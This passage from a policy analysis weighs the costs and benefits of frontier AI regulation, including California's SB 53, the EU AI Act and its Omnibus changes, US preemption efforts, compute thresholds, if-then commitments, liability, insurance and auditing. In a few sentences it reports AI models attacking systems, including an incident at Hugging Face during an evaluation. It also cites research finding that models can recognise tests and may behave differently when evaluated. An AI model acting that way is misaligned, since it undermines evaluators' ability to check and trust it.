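| Yearly outside audit | Required from 2026 | Dropped |
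| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |
| Public computing cluster (CalCompute) | Yes | Planning only |
| Maximum fine, first violation | 10% of the cost of the training compute, if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat | $1 million |

SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, and its revenue test further limits how much it applies to small companies. If Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 was that it ignored smaller models, SB 53 doesn't resolve that objection, although a state department must now suggest updates to the definitions every year. The two bills differ far more in what they require of large developers. When he signed SB 53, Newsom said it "strikes that balance" between protecting communities and letting the industry thrive, but he didn't estimate its effect on either.

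A rough calculation suggests that the case for vetoing SB 1047 depends on how far fear of lawsuits would have slowed releases or driven companies away, which nobody had estimated. Suppose the bill's extra duties would have cost developers $100 million a year more than SB 53 does, a figure invented for illustration. They would have been worthwhile if they cut the yearly probability of the $13 trillion catastrophe by 1 in 130,000, so compliance costs alone could hardly justify the veto unless audits and a duty of care achieve almost nothing. But if slower releases and company departures had cost California 0.1% of its roughly $4 trillion economy, the required reduction would have been about 1 in 3,250.

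### The EU: a price for paperwork

The European Commission came closer to a full analysis in the impact assessment it published with its proposal for the AI Act in 2021. The assessment compared several options, from a voluntary label to binding duties for every AI system. The Commission chose binding duties for high-risk systems and voluntary codes for the rest. It expected a supplier to spend €6,000 to €7,000 on compliance for an average system costing €170,000, and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification. It expected total compliance costs of between €100 million and €500 million by 2025. It described the benefits for safety and fundamental rights in words, without estimating how many people the Act would protect.

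The assessment also mostly concerned uses such as hiring, credit and policing, and barely covered catastrophes. It appeared a year and a half before ChatGPT. Parliament and the member states added the duties for general-purpose models during the negotiations that followed, without a new assessment. The EU therefore never applied its own procedure for weighing costs and benefits to the part of the Act that deals with systemic risk from frontier models.

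Political attention in the EU then shifted towards the burden of regulation. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on Europe's competitiveness to the Commission. According to the report, the EU had around 100 laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. A year later Draghi urged the EU to pause the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems until it better understood their drawbacks. By then the Commission had set a target of cutting companies' administrative burden by a quarter, a saving it estimated at €37.5 billion a year.

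In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws, and said it would save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That figure also covers changes to rules on data, cookies and the reporting of cyberattacks, so the AI changes alone would save companies much less. The AI part became law in July 2026. It postponed the duties on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

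The Commission's main reason was that the technical standards were late, which is a fairly strong argument. But before the proposal came out, more than 100 civil society groups and trade unions had called the plans the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. One practical worry is that the Act mostly exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the duties start, unless the supplier later makes significant changes to their design. An employer could therefore buy a biased hiring tool in 2027 and keep using it for years after the deadline. The €5 billion figure includes the supplier's savings on paperwork but not the harm to applicants whom the tool wrongly rejects.

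The Omnibus relaxed rules whose costs the EU had estimated but left in place the main duties for frontier models, whose costs it had not estimated. The postponement is therefore poor evidence that Europe has decided to accept more catastrophic risk for the sake of growth. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told a G20 meeting in September that she wanted more innovation but also warned of new threats and pointed to the recent attacks by AI models, according to InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026).

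### Washington's attempts to override the states

In the United States, the argument is largely about whether a national law should override state AI laws, which is called preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and a second attempt at preemption through the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

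Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. His executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department and other agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" ones. It also threatened to withhold some federal money, including grants from a $42.5 billion broadband programme, from states that kept such laws. The administration argued that a patchwork of state rules burdens companies and that America has to keep pace with China. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) describes objections from both parties. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, said that "an executive order can't block states". He is broadly right, because a president can challenge state laws in court and attach some conditions to grants, but only Congress or an agency acting under a statute can displace a valid state law.

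The order did not estimate the cost of the patchwork of state laws. For frontier developers, that cost depends on how much the laws differ. Suppose a company with $500 million in revenue spends $3 million a year to comply with its first state law. If nine more states copy that law and each adds $300,000 in filing costs, the total is $5.7 million, or 1.1% of revenue. If each of the nine has different requirements that add another $3 million, the total is $30 million, or 6%. So far California, New York and Illinois have mostly copied one another, which puts the real cost nearer the low end.

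Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page alternative draft on 4 June 2026. It would have stopped states from regulating how developers build AI models for three years, but not from regulating how people use AI. In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had a federal duty to publish a safety framework and hire licensed auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) adds that both the duties and the freeze on state laws would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

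This was stricter than the state laws, since California requires no audits and Illinois will require one a year from 2028. Labour unions and consumer groups still rejected the draft within hours, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. They had a reason to distrust the exchange, since states would have lost the power to respond to any new danger that appeared during the three years, and Congress has been slow to act on AI.

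Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into smaller bills so that each could go to the committee responsible for its subject. Eleven of them cleared the House science committee in July (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The rules for frontier developers went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which had not had a hearing by mid-September.

The Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in November. More than half of voters said in an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. According to the November roundup by Lau and colleagues, Trahan began rewriting the FRONTIER Act, possibly without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes by 1 December.

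| Measure | State laws it would displace | Federal duties in their place |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, December 2025 | Any that officials consider "onerous", through lawsuits and conditions on grants | No safety duties in the order itself |
| Obernolte-Trahan draft, June 2026 | Laws on how developers build models, for three years | Safety frameworks, incident reports and audits every six months |
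| Trahan's rewrite, November 2026 | Only laws less strict than the federal one | Wider incident reporting, and disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models |

The main disagreement is in the last two rows. The June draft would have made federal law a ceiling, so a developer could follow one set of rules in every state. Trahan's rewrite would make it a floor, so a company would save the cost of duplicate filings in states with weaker laws but still have to obey any state that went further. Because developers usually release one model nationwide, the strictest large state would set the rule for the whole country, much as it can today.

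Supporters of a ceiling say it is unfair for Texans to wait for a model because of a California law they had no vote on. The law's safety benefits also cross state lines. If it prevents a catastrophe, Texans benefit without having contributed, so a state that considers only its own residents may regulate too little. Both points support having a national rule, but they don't establish how strict it should be.

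Any bill that this Congress doesn't pass will lapse in early January, and a new bill will need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber. The Democrats will have 56 of 100 senators and at least 259 of 435 representatives, short of the 67 and 290 needed to override a veto. A compromise between a floor and a ceiling may be the only version that can become law before 2029.

### The range of official opinion

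Lighter regulation has wider international support than stricter regulation. In September 2026, ministers from every G20 member, including China and Russia, endorsed the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), a non-binding American text. It advises governments to apply existing rules for each sector first and to write new ones only for problems that current law can't handle. It also advises officials to consider "the opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption" when they evaluate a rule. The published text doesn't advise governments to avoid creating new regulators, although Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* reports that it does.

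The principles sensibly include the cost of delay, but they have no matching item for irreversible harm. An official who followed them exactly would count the patients waiting for a new drug and might never consider the million deaths in the break-even example. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, defended a similar approach at the same meeting, urging governments to regulate "practical and actual harm" and leave hypothetical harm alone.

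Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced their bill the same month. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. After that, each advanced system would need approval before release. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), and a court could force a company to dissolve. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill.

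Much would depend on how the bill defines superintelligence. MeriTalk's *Sen. Bernie Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes a summary in which the term includes any system that matches human performance across a broad range of cognitive tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could argue that some existing models already qualify, although most people who fear superintelligence have something far more powerful in mind.

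The bill's supporters gave no figure for its cost either, but the earlier estimates of delay allow a rough one. If AI adds one percentage point to American growth and a pause delays that boost by a year, the loss is worth about $6.6 trillion today. (This is probably too high, since people could keep using existing models.) For a catastrophe that would kill a million people, the pause would have to lower the probability by about 51 percentage points to justify that loss, which is hard to believe. For one that would kill all 340 million Americans, a reduction of 0.15 percentage points would be enough. A legislator's view of the Sanders bill therefore depends heavily on whether she thinks AI could plausibly kill everyone, which cost-benefit analysis can't settle.

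## Can rules be limited to the firms and moments that matter?

A pause on all advanced AI is expensive partly because it stops harmless systems along with dangerous ones. A rule should cost less if it covers only the companies that could cause a catastrophe, or takes effect only when there is evidence of danger. The frontier AI laws in Europe and the United States mainly take the first approach, selecting companies by the compute used to train their models and, under the US state laws, by revenue.

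### Who is above the line

The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold ten times higher and reserve their heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, as Davis Wright Tremaine explains. Compute is a convenient test because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, and few developers can afford that much. According to *SB 53 FAQs*, an explainer on an earlier draft of the California bill, a run of 10^26 operations would cost in the high tens of millions of dollars, and only OpenAI and xAI had publicly trained a model with that much compute.

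The law firm Akerman estimates that the Illinois act applies to "perhaps a dozen companies", including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) counts models instead of companies.

| Law | Training compute | Revenue | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Above 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | No line | About 30 public models worldwide in April 2025 (Kumar and Manning) |
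| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million | Two developers known to be above the compute line in 2025 (*SB 53 FAQs*) |
| New York RAISE Act | Above 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million | Presumably the same companies as in Illinois |
| Illinois SB 315 | Above 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million | Perhaps a dozen companies (Akerman) |

The revenue threshold spares small firms a fixed cost that would be a heavy burden for them, but revenue is a poor sign of danger. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. If such a company trained a model above the compute threshold, the Illinois General Assembly's text would require it to report serious incidents and publish the model's release date, languages and intended uses. It wouldn't have to publish an assessment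 of catastrophic risk, and the main penalty clause applies only to large developers.

The EU's AI Act sets no revenue threshold, so a start-up that trains a model with more than 10^25 operations has the same main duties as Google. The Act focuses on supporting small firms instead of exempting them from these duties. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the July amendments extended this focus to somewhat larger firms.

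### Why a fixed line goes out of date

Suppose a dangerous ability takes 3 × 10^26 operations to train today and the amount needed falls by two-thirds each year. After about a year, a developer could produce it without crossing the American threshold, and after a little over three years, without crossing the EU's. California's legislators foresaw this and acknowledged in the findings of AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law.

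*The Closing Window* (2026) gives two conditions for a training threshold to work. Advanced models must require large, monitored clusters of chips, and models below the threshold must not be dangerous. Training methods that use less compute could put dangerous models below the threshold. Distributed training, which spreads one run over many small clusters, could remove the need for large clusters even if the total compute stays high.

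Compute thresholds miss some dangerous models and will also cover many ordinary ones. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 165 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028 (90% range 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (45 to 148), assuming that the compute used for AI grows about fourfold a year. Some of the models they count will be available only in China, where neither the EU nor the United States would regulate them. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites a similar projection of about 30 models above the American threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

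Officials therefore have reasons both to lower the threshold and to raise it, and no single number can satisfy both. Lowering it would keep a known danger covered, while raising it would spare developers whose models are no longer unusual.

Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. But if the largest run grew from 10^27 to 10^28 operations, a model trained with 5 × 10^26 would no longer be covered, even though it was no safer than before. Developers would also need to know how much compute their rivals had used, which is often secret. A moving threshold suits rules meant to catch new and unpredictable abilities, while a fixed one suits rules aimed at dangers officials already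 know about.

### Gains after training, and firms that stop short

Developers and users can make a model more capable after training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes several ways, such as letting the model reason for longer or connecting it to tools and a persistent memory. As an illustration rather than a measurement, Ansari suggests that a system might match a model trained with 10^26 operations using a hundredth of the training compute if it used much more compute for each answer. The laws would not cover such a system. Illinois counts a developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the 10^26 operations, but not the compute that the finished model uses to answer questions.

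*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends a measure that includes inference compute, the computing a model uses to answer questions. A regulator would struggle to apply such a measure before a model's release, because nobody yet knows how much compute users will devote to a hard question. Adding up all use after release would mostly single out popular chatbots.

Another gap concerns companies that modify someone else's model. Under European Commission guidelines from 2025, such a company normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Fine-tuning typically uses less than 1%, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A small firm could remove a model's safeguards and stay far below the limit.

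A fixed threshold may also change what companies do. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes a worry that developers will stop just short of 10^26 operations, or arrange their business to keep revenue under $500 million. Splitting a company in two wouldn't help in Illinois, which counts affiliates' revenue together. Staying under the compute threshold probably isn't worthwhile under present laws either, since few developers would give up a better model to save a few million dollars in compliance costs. Avoidance would be a bigger problem if exceeding the threshold meant waiting months for approval.

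The EU partly addresses these problems by letting the Commission designate models below the threshold of 10^25 operations, using evidence such as test results or the number of business users. A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to models the threshold misses (the California Assembly's committee analysis of SB 53 summarises these powers). These powers make the rule harder to evade, but they also make it harder for firms to predict whether it will apply to them. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months.

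Most defenders of compute thresholds see them as only a first step. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats them as an initial filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, and Ansari considers them useful but insufficient. Flagging many harmless models matters little if the next step is a cheap test.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that a law could apply to companies that spend very large sums on AI research and development. It would cover a company's overall conduct, including its security and internal use of AI, regardless of how much compute went into any one model.

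The attack on Hugging Face supports the case for company-wide rules. It happened during an internal evaluation, so duties that begin when a company releases a model would have come too late. Company-wide rules would also end arguments over whether an updated model counts as a new one. The state laws already partly take this approach by requiring large developers to assess the risks of using their own models internally.

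Spending thresholds also go out of date, for the same reason as compute thresholds. A law covering companies that spend over $1 billion a year would miss a small laboratory that could train a dangerous model for $30 million. It could also burden a large company whose research is mostly harmless. Furman objects more generally that regulators should focus on "outputs and consequences" instead of inputs and methods, and compute and research budgets are both inputs. His advice works well for medical devices, where a regulator can watch what happens to patients, but a regulator who waited to observe a catastrophe would be too late. Testing what a model can do is a compromise between regulating inputs and waiting for consequences.

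### Rules that start when a test finds danger

Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) proposes commitments of the form "if a model can do X, its developer must have safeguards Y". If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer must delay. One of his examples of X is guiding a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction.

Delaying only the models that a test flags as dangerous helps growth because most harmless models can be released without waiting. Suppose five of every 100 new models are dangerous, and a test detects four of the five but also wrongly flags one in ten of the harmless ones. This rule would delay about 14 releases, while a compulsory waiting period would delay all 100. The test would miss one dangerous model, but a general wait would stop that model only if someone found the danger in the meantime.

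In May 2025, Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it couldn't rule out, though it hadn't established, that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Acting on incomplete evidence didn't prevent the company from releasing the model with extra filters and better protection against theft. But Anthropic had set the danger level, interpreted the tests and chosen the safeguards itself.

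State law leaves those decisions with the company, which can weaken its published framework if it explains why. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Companies may therefore relax such commitments just when competition is most intense. A legislature could instead write the danger levels into law and require independent testing, though the levels would then take longer to change.

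Independent tests can fail too. A model that passes may become dangerous later, when somebody connects it to better tools, so developers need to repeat the tests after release. Models may also behave differently during a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) reports that leading models could distinguish tests from ordinary use much better than chance. The danger may also arise during the test itself, as it did for Hugging Face, so some safeguards have to be in place before anyone has evidence that they are necessary.

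### Rules that start after an incident

Incident reports provide evidence from outside the laboratory. In Illinois, the developer judges whether an event meets the legal definition of an incident, and if it does, then has 72 hours to report it. The state's emergency agency and attorney general must review the report and may pass it to legislators or federal officials. The reporting rules don't give the agency or the attorney general power to suspend the model. From 2029, the agency must publish a yearly summary and may recommend changes to the act. To avoid duplicate paperwork, a developer may instead follow a federal rule that Illinois has recognised as at least as strict.

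Aviation regulators can respond more strongly, but their response can still fail. When a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and killed 189 people, American regulators had a report and the power to act on it, but they underestimated the fault and ordered changes to the flight manual. They did not ground the plane until March 2019, three days after a second crash killed another 157 people.

AI regulators will have even less information if they hear only about disasters. Under the state laws, most kinds of incident are reportable only if someone has been harmed, which excludes many near misses. A lower reporting threshold would give earlier warning, but it would also create more paperwork and require developers to reveal more about their security failures. Those burdens seem small compared with delaying every release. But reports alone don't make anyone safer, so the law also has to specify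 what officials can do when they receive one.

### Expiry dates and regular updates

A sunset clause ends a rule on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. This limits the damage from a mistake, because a useless rule expires without a repeal, but useful rules can expire too. America's Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, which required high-risk chemical plants to protect themselves against theft and attack, lapsed in July 2023. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to extend them, but Senator Rand Paul's objection blocked quick approval in the Senate.

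Catastrophic risk also makes it hard to judge whether a rule deserves renewal. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is one in 1,000, there is a 99.7% chance that three years will pass without one, even if the rule does nothing. Opponents could cite those years as proof that the rule was unnecessary, and supporters as proof that it worked. Reviewers would need other evidence, such as how many dangerous faults developers found and how quickly they fixed them.

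Legislators can also keep the rule and regularly update its threshold. An earlier draft of SB 53 let California's attorney general adjust which developers it covered. After objections, legislators replaced that power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology. The department must consider scientific developments and other jurisdictions' standards (Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* describes the yearly assessment).

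The first recommendations are due in January 2027. If legislators acted on them that year, the new definition would normally take effect in January 2028, 27 months after Newsom signed the law. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds a year, it would by then be about a twelfth of its level at the signing. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new statute, which is faster but gives officials more power. As a compromise, an agency could be allowed to change the threshold immediately, with the change expiring after a year unless legislators approved it.

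### What happened in regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a trial in which a firm offers a new product to a limited number of customers while the regulator relaxes some rules or helps the firm comply. The regulator supervises the trial, can stop it, and decides what the firm must do before a full launch.

The best evidence comes from British finance, where the Financial Conduct Authority opened a sandbox in 2016. In *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024) found that firms raised 15% more capital after entering, relative to firms that had not entered, and were 50% more likely to raise any capital. The regulator chose the participants, so some of the difference may reflect its ability to pick promising firms. The researchers reduced this problem by using differences in when groups of firms entered.

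There is much less evidence on safety. The British study measured firms' performance but not harm to their customers. Utah has a sandbox for legal services that tracks complaints, and *Legal Innovation After Reform* (Engstrom and colleagues, 2022) found no sign of substantial harm to consumers. But clients who receive bad legal advice may not realise it, so a lack of complaints is only weak evidence of safety.

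The EU's AI Act requires member states to set up AI sandboxes. A participant that follows the agreed plan in good faith avoids fines under the Act but stays liable for damage to others. A sandbox could help the start-up with hospital triage software, because doctors could check its decisions on a few hundred patients. Sandboxes suit frontier models less well, because a trial with 100 customers doesn't limit the damage if one of them uses the model to attack a power grid.

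### Comparing the designs

The table marks which judgements rest on evidence, which on forecasts and which only on reasoning.

| Design | Expected safety | Growth cost | Loss of liberty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute line | Falls as training gets cheaper (evidence on costs) | Low at first, rising as more models cross it (forecast) | Small for most people (reasoning) |
| Line that moves with the frontier | Covers new abilities but drops older dangerous models (reasoning) | Steady, at about 15 new models a year (forecast) | Small for most people (reasoning) |
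| Company-based rule | Covers internal use but misses cheap laboratories (reasoning) | Low if few companies qualify (reasoning) | Reaches further into a company's affairs (reasoning) |
| If-then rule | Depends on tests that models can sometimes recognise (evidence) | Low for models that pass (reasoning) | Mostly limited to models that fail (reasoning) |
| Review after incidents | Often too late for the first disaster (evidence from aviation) | Low until an incident (reasoning) | Low until an incident (reasoning) |
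| Sunset clause | Protection can lapse by accident (evidence from chemical plants) | Ends if the rule lapses (reasoning) | Ends if the rule lapses (reasoning) |
| Sandbox | Mostly unknown; few signs of harm in legal services (weak evidence) | Probably negative, since firms raised more money (evidence from finance) | Less restriction for firms admitted (reasoning) |

No single design does well in every column, but a government can combine designs. It could use a low compute threshold to decide who must run a cheap test, and impose expensive duties only on developers whose models fail. Suppose the test costs $200,000 per model, the full duties cost $10 million per model, and a tenth of models fail. Applying the full duties to all 165 models in Kumar and Manning's forecast for the EU's threshold would cost $1.65 billion. Testing them all and applying the duties only to those that fail would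 cost about $200 million.

Part of that saving could pay for lowering the line to 10^24 operations. If that brought in another 1,000 models, testing them would cost $200 million more. If one in 50 of these smaller models failed, the full duties on those 20 models would add another $200 million, for a total of about $600 million. If one in ten failed, the total would be about $1.4 billion, and most of the saving would be gone. Many small developers would also face a test for the first time, so the government would have to decide whether to pay for it.

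## Can liability, insurance and outside auditors replace direct rules?

Officials who require tests, licences or waiting periods have to decide in advance which precautions a company must take. Many economists would rather let the company decide and make it pay for any harm it causes. The company then has a financial reason to find the cheapest way to prevent harm, and it doesn't need permission to build.

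Suppose a company's AI agent sometimes deletes customers' files, causing them an average of $10 million in damage a year. An automatic filter would cost $1 million and prevent 80% of the damage. Human reviewers would cost $6 million and prevent 90%. If the company has to pay for the remaining damage, it would spend a total of $3 million with the filter and $7 million with the reviewers, so it will choose the filter. A regulator who didn't know these figures might have required the reviewers and wasted $4 million.

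In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell set out when liability works. It works well when companies know more than officials about their own risks, and it is cheap to run because courts act only after harm. It works badly when a company couldn't pay for all the harm it might do or is likely to escape a lawsuit. Frontier AI developers do know more than officials, which favours liability, but their worst accidents could cost more than they own and be hard to trace back to them.

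### A company can lose only what it owns

Suppose a company worth $500 billion could cause $5 trillion of harm. It would go bankrupt after paying at most a tenth of the damages, and probably less, because few investors would still value it at $500 billion after the disaster.

If the chance of disaster is one in 1,000 a year, the expected harm is $5 billion a year and the company's expected bill is at most $500 million. A safeguard that costs $1 billion and halves the risk would save society $2.5 billion but save the company at most $250 million. A company that considered only its own losses would not buy it.

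Victims also have to prove what caused the harm. If a terrorist used a chatbot's advice to make a pathogen, the victims' families would have to find out what he asked and show that the answer made a difference. The developer could reply that he might have learned the same thing from another model or a textbook. If courts could trace only one in five such attacks to the developer, its expected bill would fall to $100 million, or 2% of the expected harm. The developer would expect to pay nothing for human extinction, since nobody would be left to sue.

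Liability can also make companies too careful, because they receive only part of the value they create. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had captured only about 2% of the value of their innovations. If an AI product brings the public $10 billion of benefits, earns its developer $1 billion and causes $2 billion of harm, a developer that must pay for all the harm will drop the product, even though its benefits exceed the harm. Liability is most useful for frequent, traceable accidents of moderate size, and least useful for the catastrophes that frontier safety laws are meant to prevent.

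### Paying for a catastrophe before it happens

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes strict liability for harm from advanced AI, so that a developer would pay even if it had taken reasonable care. Under the usual negligence rule, victims must show that the developer should have done something differently, which is hard when nobody knows how to make these systems safe. Strict liability also gives the developer a reason to consider whether to train a risky model at all.

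Weil's more unusual proposal is for courts to award punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's loss) when an accident could easily have been a catastrophe. Suppose a kind of AI agent would cause, on average, 1,000 small accidents for every $5 trillion catastrophe. If courts added $5 billion to the damages for each small accident, developers would on average have paid for the catastrophe before it happened. A company worth $500 billion could afford a $5 billion payment.

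The attack on Hugging Face is the kind of near miss he has in mind, but courts would struggle to apply his method. Nobody knows how many near misses to expect for each catastrophe, so a jury would have to guess. American courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the victim's loss would be constitutional. If a break-in cost its victim $10 million, a $5 billion award would be 500 times the loss. The method also fails if the first serious accident is the catastrophe.

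### Insurance, and what insurers did about AI

Weil would also make developers carry liability insurance. An insurer that has to pay for accidents has reason to inspect its customers and charge reckless ones more, so insurers would do some of the regulator's work. But insurers can go bankrupt too. American property and casualty insurers together held a surplus of roughly $1 trillion at the end of 2024, about a fifth of the harm in the example.

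Some insurers have sought to limit their coverage of AI risk. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, offered optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not an AI fault that caused thousands of losses at once. That is a danger when thousands of businesses rely on the same model.

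Other insurers saw a chance to sell AI cover. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay out when an AI tool performs worse than promised. Another start-up, AIUC, combines insurance for AI agents with an audit against its own safety standard. These products suit a company whose agent deletes files, but the cover available to the largest developers is tiny compared with the worst case. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one source thought the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million would cover only 0.006% of a $5 trillion loss.

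Governments can cover losses that private insurers can't. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American nuclear operators buy about $500 million of private insurance per site. If an accident costs more, all operators share the extra cost, up to a total of about $16 billion. Above that, the law caps their liability and leaves the rest to Congress. Sharing the cost gives each operator a reason to care about the others' safety, but the cap protects them all from the full cost of the worst accidents.

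A similar cap for AI would make compensation more certain, but it wouldn't lead the company in the example to buy its safeguard. Cristian Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that the government charge developers a fee based on their estimated risk. To cover the $4.5 trillion that the company couldn't pay, the fee would be $4.5 billion a year. The safeguard would halve that fee, so the company would spend the $1 billion to buy it. But Trout would set the fees by surveying experts, so officials would still need an estimate of catastrophic risk that nobody can check.

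Some supporters of liability also want direct rules. Lau and colleagues report that the business group Leadership Now Project has called for both AI liability rules and government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

### A market for regulators

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that the government set a target, such as a maximum rate of serious break-ins by AI agents, and license private regulators that can show their methods achieve it. Every developer would have to hire one of these regulators and obey its rules, and the regulators would compete for customers. A regulator could lose its licence if its customers missed the target.

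Competition among private regulators could lower the cost of safety, because a regulator that found a cheaper test would attract customers, and it could change its methods without waiting for a legislature. It could also pay engineers more than a government agency can. But developers might choose the most lenient regulator, so the scheme depends on the government noticing poor results.

The government could judge how well private regulators prevent break-ins by counting incidents. Catastrophes are too rare for that, so a clean record would be uninformative, as it would be in the review of a sunset clause. The government would have to judge the regulators by near misses or by inspecting their methods, which requires much of the expertise it had hoped to buy from them.

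### Who checks the developers?

On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two California laws that borrow parts of this idea. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to develop criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must also write procedures for suspending them, for instance over conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls it a voluntary framework, meaning that no developer has to hire one of these auditors.

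An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to set both minimum and stricter safety standards, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Under a proposal by Dean Ball, summarised in *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026), companies that obtained a private safety certificate, under government supervision, would be protected from lawsuits over misuse of their products. SB 813 offers much less protection. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. That keeps the victim's right to compensation, but it gives a developer only a modest reason to pay for an audit.

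The second California law regulates the auditors. From January 2029, anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law must register (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Registered auditors may not judge their own work or negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. They may not assign to an audit anyone who worked on its subject at the company in the previous 12 months. They must also disclose what they couldn't examine. MLex (2026) sees the two laws as groundwork for compulsory audits later.

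An Illinois law requires large developers to undergo yearly audits from 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's text gives auditors access to everything they reasonably need, but a developer can require them to work on its premises and can restrict their note-taking. The auditors' report must assess the developer's internal controls and describe any material departures from its safety framework. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

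Like SB 53, the audit rule gives developers a reason to promise little, because auditors mainly check a developer against its own framework. A $1 million fine is only 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company the rule covers. The publicity from a bad report may matter more than the fine, particularly to business customers and insurers.

Eastland and Cook's *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* reported in July that the Trump administration was considering an AI regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It would be modelled on FINRA, the private body that supervises American stockbrokers. Demis Hassabis, then the head of Google DeepMind, had just published a similar plan. Under his plan, described in Le360's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google travaillent à un régulateur de l'IA* (2026), the industry would fund the body and the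 most advanced companies would submit new models for review before selling them.

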